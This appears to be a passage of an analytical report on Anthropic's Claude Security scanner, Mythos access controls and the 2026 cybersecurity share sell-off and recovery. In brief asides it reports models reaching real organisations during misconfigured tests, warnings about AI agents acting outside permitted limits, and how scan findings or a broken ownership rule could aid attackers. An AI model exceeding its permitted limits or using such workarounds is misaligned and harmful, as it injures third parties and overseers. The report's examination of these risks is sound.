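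The best reply is that even a few months' delay helps, which is Anthropic's argument for Project Glasswing. A filter can also push attackers towards weaker models.

The case for equipping defenders first is a good argument for restricting Mythos if the model was better than what attackers could already get, because Anthropic gave it to selected defenders first. The argument gives little support to the February preview, because attackers could buy access to Opus 4.6 before defenders could apply for the tool.

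### From application to public beta

On 30 April, Anthropic opened a beta of the tool, now called Claude Security, to all Enterprise customers without requiring them to apply. The beta excluded Team customers, who had been eligible for the preview. Anthropic said access for them and for subscribers to its individual Max plan was "coming soon".

That access was still unavailable in December, more than seven months later. Anthropic's help page still lists the tool as a beta for Enterprise plans only. Team customers can use the plugin, which is open to all Claude Code users, but it runs on the models their account includes and can't run the hosted tool's Mythos scans. Smaller companies are more likely to be on a Team plan and less likely to have security staff, so some of the defenders who most need help have the weaker version.

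Anthropic tightened the restrictions on its models as it opened the product to more customers. The beta ran on Opus 4.7, which automatically blocked requests that suggested prohibited or high-risk cyber use. Anthropic kept the stronger Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners. By early June it had extended Mythos access to roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to TNW's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*, which also reported that unauthorised users had already gained access once.

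### Vetting the user

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing's access arrangements with the Cyber Verification Program. The expanded programme has three tiers, and all of them include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
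| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, where Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each organisation, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The Defense tier is much easier to join. An independent researcher on a basic paid plan can apply with a government photo ID, a description of their security work and possibly a live selfie. In six months, Anthropic went from giving Mythos to a small group of chosen organisations to accepting applications from individuals.

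These checks are much stronger than the ownership promise. Red Team applicants need evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and the organisation must attest that it runs background checks. Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain data so it can monitor for misuse. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic.

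The rules for contractors are clearer here than in Claude Security's terms. Membership covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells to clients. Under an approved managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic checks who applicants are more thoroughly than whether they have permission for a particular test. For example, an in-house red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic takes that confirmation on trust.

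### Findings without the model

Claude Security customers don't need to pass these checks to benefit from Mythos. Since 21 August, Mythos has scanned their code and returned findings, but they can't give it instructions directly. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer a model, and that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs. For instance, a customer can't ask the scanner to write an exploit. Claude Security writes patches and chats about the project using models that the customer's organisation already has.

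TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) connected this design to an incident Anthropic had disclosed in July, in which three of its models reached real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The connection is weak because the tests were Anthropic's own, and restricting what customers receive would not have prevented the incident.

Restricting the output removes the most dangerous uses of direct access, but the findings are still useful to an attacker. According to Anthropic, each finding identifies the files and lines involved and explains how someone would reach and exploit the flaw. An attacker could give that explanation to another model and ask it to write the exploit.

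The ownership rule therefore matters more in December than it did in February. In February, a customer who broke it gained little beyond what they could have got from Opus 4.6 directly. Now, a customer who breaks it gets a Mythos scan of someone else's code without needing Cyber Verification Program approval. Anthropic could catch some violations by comparing submitted code with public repositories, but this would also flag the many companies that include open-source libraries in their products, and it would miss stolen private code.

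## Why cybersecurity shares fell

Anthropic announced Claude Code Security at 1:00 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 20 February, and cybersecurity shares began falling within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). Anthropic had just begun taking applications for the preview, so investors had no independent results and were guessing how the tool would affect companies that already sell security products.

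### The falls on Friday and Monday

JFrog, which sells software for storing and securing developers' packages, fell the most. Most of the Friday figures below are closing falls from CTech's *Cyber stocks plunge, but Anthropic’s security tool isn’t a killer app*. *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (Suresh, 2026) gives the figure for Palo Alto Networks. The Monday column shows the range across several news reports.

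| Company | Main business | Friday 20 Feb | Monday 23 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Storing and securing software packages | nearly 25% | – |
| SailPoint | Managing identities and access | 9.4% | 6–9% |
| Okta | Managing identities and logins | 9.2% | 4–6% |
| Cloudflare | Protecting networks and websites | 8.1% | 7–9% |
| CrowdStrike | Detecting intruders on computers and other devices | about 8% | 9–11% |
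| Zscaler | Protecting networks through the cloud | 5.5% | 9–11% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protecting networks | 1.5% | 2–5% |

The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, which holds shares in many cybersecurity companies, lost 4.9% on Friday and reached its lowest level since November 2023.

Reports of CrowdStrike's fall on Monday differed, probably because reporters took their prices at different times of day. Digital Today cited CNBC for 9%, B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) gave nearly 10%, and Quinn's *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling* cited Reuters for about 11%. Friday's coverage varied in the same way. A report quoted in Slashdot's *Cyber Stocks Slide As Anthropic Unveils 'Claude Code Security'* (2026) had CrowdStrike down as much as 6.5% and the Global X fund down 3.8%, both smaller than the falls at the close.

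Even closing figures differ depending on the starting price. The research firm Forrester put CrowdStrike's Friday fall at 7.3% in *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, measuring from that day's opening price of $419.28 to the close of $388.60. The usual method starts from the previous day's close, which was about $422, judging by Fintool's *Anthropic Unleashes AI Security Tool, Cyber Stocks Crater Up to 7%* (2026), which reported the shares down 5.0% at $401 during the session. By that method, the fall was about 7.9%.

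Neither figure isolates the effect of the announcement. US markets open at 9:30 a.m., so both include three and a half hours of trading before the news. An event study would measure the effect better, by starting from the price just before 1:00 p.m. and subtracting the fall expected from the rest of the market's movement that afternoon.

For example, if CrowdStrike had stood at $415 at 12:59 p.m., its fall to $388.60 would be 6.4%. If the whole market fell 1% that afternoon, and CrowdStrike usually moves 1.2% for every 1% the market moves, the market's fall would account for 1.2 points. The remaining 5.2 points would be the estimated effect of the news. The $415 and the market figures are invented, and the published figures do not include this adjustment.

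Software shares would be a poor comparison if they fell because of the same announcement, since subtracting their fall from that of cybersecurity shares would remove part of the effect. Still, a sell-off that began within minutes of the news is strong evidence that the announcement caused at least some of it.

### What the tool could replace

Whether the falls made sense depends largely on whether Claude Code Security does a job that customers now pay these companies to do. It checks code before release, while most of the companies in the table protect systems that are already running.

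A code scanner might find the missing ownership check on the online shop's refund page, and the shop could then repair it. That repair wouldn't stop an intruder from logging in with an employee's stolen password, so the shop would still need a service like Okta's to control who gets in and one like CrowdStrike's to notice suspicious activity on its computers. It would also need a service like Cloudflare's to protect its website from attackers who try to flood it with traffic.

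Bank of America's analysts named JFrog and GitLab as the kind of code-scanning business that Claude Code Security mainly challenges, B2B News reported. But scanning is only part of what either company sells. GitLab also hosts its customers' code, and JFrog's customers would still need somewhere to store their software packages if they did all their scanning with Claude.

CSIS considered Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck Software the most exposed because application security is their core business. All four were privately owned, so investors who wanted to bet against code scanning had to sell shares of public companies that were, at best, partial competitors of the new tool.

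If share prices had fallen because investors expected Claude Code Security to replace existing products, companies that scan code should have lost far more than companies that manage logins. JFrog's fall fits that pattern, but GitLab's doesn't. Forrester, using the same method for both, found that GitLab fell 8.7% and Okta, which manages logins, fell 8.3%, although a code scanner was a serious competitive threat only to GitLab.

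### Fear of what comes next

Investors could sell CrowdStrike's shares without believing that Claude Code Security competed with the company, because a share price reflects profits expected over many years, and AI companies might take more of the security budget later. Forrester expected the companies that had just entered code security to automate the detection and investigation of attacks next, which is much closer to CrowdStrike's business.

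A modest change in those odds can justify a large fall. Suppose investors had seen a 10% chance that AI companies would eventually halve CrowdStrike's profits. The shares would then be worth 95% of their value without the threat. If the announcement raised the chance to 25%, that figure would drop to 87.5%, and the share price would fall by 7.9%, as CrowdStrike's did on Friday.

The weakness of this argument is that the announcement revealed little new about what AI could do. Google and OpenAI had shown similar tools in October 2025, and Anthropic had published the study of more than 500 vulnerabilities two weeks earlier. Google was also as well placed as any company to replace security vendors with its own AI, but CTech pointed out that it had agreed to buy the cloud security company Wiz for $32 billion despite having an AI tool for finding and fixing flaws.

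Barclays' analysts said the sell-off "seems incongruent" because they saw Claude Code Security as a developer tool that did not compete with any of the companies they covered, including CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, SailPoint and Palo Alto Networks. CSIS thought markets had confused security checks on unreleased code with the wider security industry. Both were right about the product as it stood in February, but it could still compete with security companies later, and CSIS accepted that the fear behind the sell-off reflected a genuine risk.

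CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, made a similar argument on LinkedIn, writing that "an AI capability that scans code does not replace the Falcon platform", CrowdStrike's main product. Kurtz had an interest in calming investors, but analysts at Barclays and Bank of America had reached much the same conclusion. Benzinga quoted Bank of America's Madeline Brooks, who said that security platforms draw on private data from customers' devices and networks and can block an attack as it happens, which a code scanner cannot do.

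### The threat from bundling

Forrester thought the market was partly right. The firm dismissed the falls at CrowdStrike and Okta as contagion, meaning that fear about one kind of company had spread to others. But it expected real damage to vendors of rule-based code scanning, because Anthropic was including its scanner in a subscription many companies already had. Forrester compared this with Microsoft bundling its Defender security product into its enterprise licences. Customers can choose a bundled tool over a better one if it is good enough and seems to cost nothing extra.

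In a hypothetical example, a company pays $100,000 a year for a separate scanner that finds 100 serious flaws, or $1,000 per flaw. A bundled tool then finds 80 of the same flaws at no extra charge, so the separate scanner adds only 20, at $5,000 each. The finance department may cancel the scanner even though it is the better product.

The result depends heavily on how many flaws the bundled tool finds. If it finds only 12 of the 100, the separate scanner still adds 88, at about $1,140 each, and the customer has little reason to cancel it. Claude Security found about 12% of the known flaws in Semgrep's June test, and its scans were expensive. On those figures, the bundled tool was not free, and it missed too many flaws to replace a separate scanner. Forrester's argument is plausible for a future product but fits the product of early 2026 less well.

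### A sector already in decline

Cybersecurity shares had been falling for weeks before the announcement. The Global X fund had already lost about a tenth of its value that year. Its 3.8% fall during Friday's session took the loss to 14% and the fund to its lowest level since 2023. By the following Tuesday, the First Trust Nasdaq Cybersecurity ETF had fallen for seven weeks in a row, its longest losing streak since 2015.

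Anthropic had contributed to that decline. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) called Friday's falls the second sell-off in business software that Anthropic had triggered that month. The first followed the launch of plugins for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. An index of large American software companies fell nearly 4% in a day after the release of a plugin for legal work, and the sector lost about $830 billion in six trading days, according to CSIS.

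The selling also spread beyond security companies. IBM fell more than 13% on Monday after Anthropic said that Claude Code could help modernise programs faster when they are written in COBOL, an old language that still runs on many IBM mainframes. Quinn reported that an analyst at the investment bank Baird told Reuters the security sell-off continued the panic from earlier in the month. A nervous market helps explain why a research preview could move so many shares, including those of companies whose work it did not affect.

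Separately, Palo Alto Networks had recently cut its annual profit forecast, although its quarterly results beat expectations, and the cut could have hurt confidence in the whole industry. Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* (2026) listed Palo Alto among the companies whose shares fell significantly that week. But its shares fell only 1.5% on Friday, less than those of any other company in the table, so the forecast cut explains its losses over the week better than it explains the sudden falls that afternoon.

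### A brief rebound and a long recovery

Shares partly recovered in the days after the first falls, but the rebound didn't last. When news emerged that Anthropic was testing Mythos, before the April release to partners, the Global X fund fell 4.5% in a day to its lowest close since November 2023. AllMind AI's *Cybersecurity Companies' Stocks Fall as Anthropic Tests Powerful New Model* put the fund's loss for the year at more than 21%. CSIS took the rebound as a sign that the market had overreacted, but such a brief recovery is poor evidence of that.

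CrowdStrike's management thought the market was undervaluing the company. On 6 April, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it had bought back $150.6 million of its own shares after record quarterly results, citing a "growing disconnect" between its business and its share price. It had paid an average of $364.57 a share, 6% below the closing price on 20 February.

Anthropic soon partnered with the companies that investors had expected it to harm. On 30 April it said that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and others were building Claude Opus 4.7 into their products. The partnerships suggest that AI models can improve existing security products as well as compete with them. But the vendors still face a threat to their profits, because they now depend on a supplier that also sells its own security tools.

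CrowdStrike's shares then rose quickly. By early June they had reached a high of $785.66, about twice their 20 February close, according to MarketBeat's *Buy CrowdStrike Before the Stock Split?* (2026). The company then announced a four-for-one split, which gives shareholders four shares for each one they hold and cuts the price of each to a quarter.

*7 Cybersecurity Stocks Riding the AI Security Boom* (Castellano, 2026) reported that by September, warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI about AI agents acting outside their permitted limits had sent cybersecurity shares up. Investors who had treated AI companies as competitors in February now saw AI as a reason for customers to buy more protection.

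The November prices below show how far three of the companies had come:

| Company | Close on 20 February | Price in November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | $37.75 | $101 (6 November) | +168% |
| CrowdStrike | $388.60 | about $918, before the split (20 November) | +136% |
| Zscaler | $159.75 | about $194 (20 November) | +22% |

The CrowdStrike and Zscaler share prices can be calculated from the terms of their merger. On 23 November, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. Inquisitr's *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler in about $43.9 billion stock deal* (2026) reports that each Zscaler share would receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares, worth $260.41 in total. A CrowdStrike share was therefore worth about $229, equivalent to $918 before the split. The offer was 34% above Zscaler's last closing price, so that price was about $194. CrowdStrike's shares fell more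 than 8% before trading opened that day, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike to acquire Zscaler in $44B deal* (2026), but even after such a fall they would have been worth more than twice their February price.

These rises do not prove that the February prices were wrong. Investors had learned a lot in nine months, and the table does not adjust for the wider market. Sales are a better test of substitution, because customers who replace a product stop paying for it. By that test, customers were not abandoning CrowdStrike for a code scanner. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's quarterly revenue rose 28% from a year earlier. The annual value of the subscriptions it added, after cancellations, rose 58%.

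### The companies that scan code

JFrog's recovery is more surprising, because Forrester had called its fall the clearest signal of the threat. Its shares reached a record on 6 November after the company reported quarterly revenue up 31%, according to Globes' *JFrog stock jumps to new record after Q3 results* (2026). They rose 35% that day, but the day before they were already at almost twice their February close. Rich's *What JFrog (FROG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that demand for JFrog's security products helped the company beat its own forecast.

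JFrog's chief executive said that AI agents write code faster than developers can test it, and that companies must store, secure and manage all of it. Veracode (2026) found in October that AI-written code passed its security tests only 62% of the time on average, and 73% of the time for the two best models. Veracode sells code scanning and benefits from that finding, but the finding helps explain why demand for security checks could grow even as AI companies offer their own.

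The effect on the most exposed companies is harder to judge. Veracode's test results don't measure its sales, and security contracts often run for a year or more, so many customers may not yet have had to choose between renewing a scanner and relying on Claude. The two options are also becoming more alike. Pogorelec reported that Anthropic's October update added recurring scans and connections to other tools for managing findings. Scanning vendors have long sold similar features.

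Scanning vendors can also build on the same models, as CrowdStrike does. The Semgrep product that beat Claude Security in the June test ran on Opus 4.8. Vendors that use these models may keep their customers but have to pay for the models, so competition from AI companies could reduce their profits before it reduces their sales. JFrog showed no sign of this in the third quarter, when its operating loss narrowed to $1.8 million from $21.6 million a year earlier.
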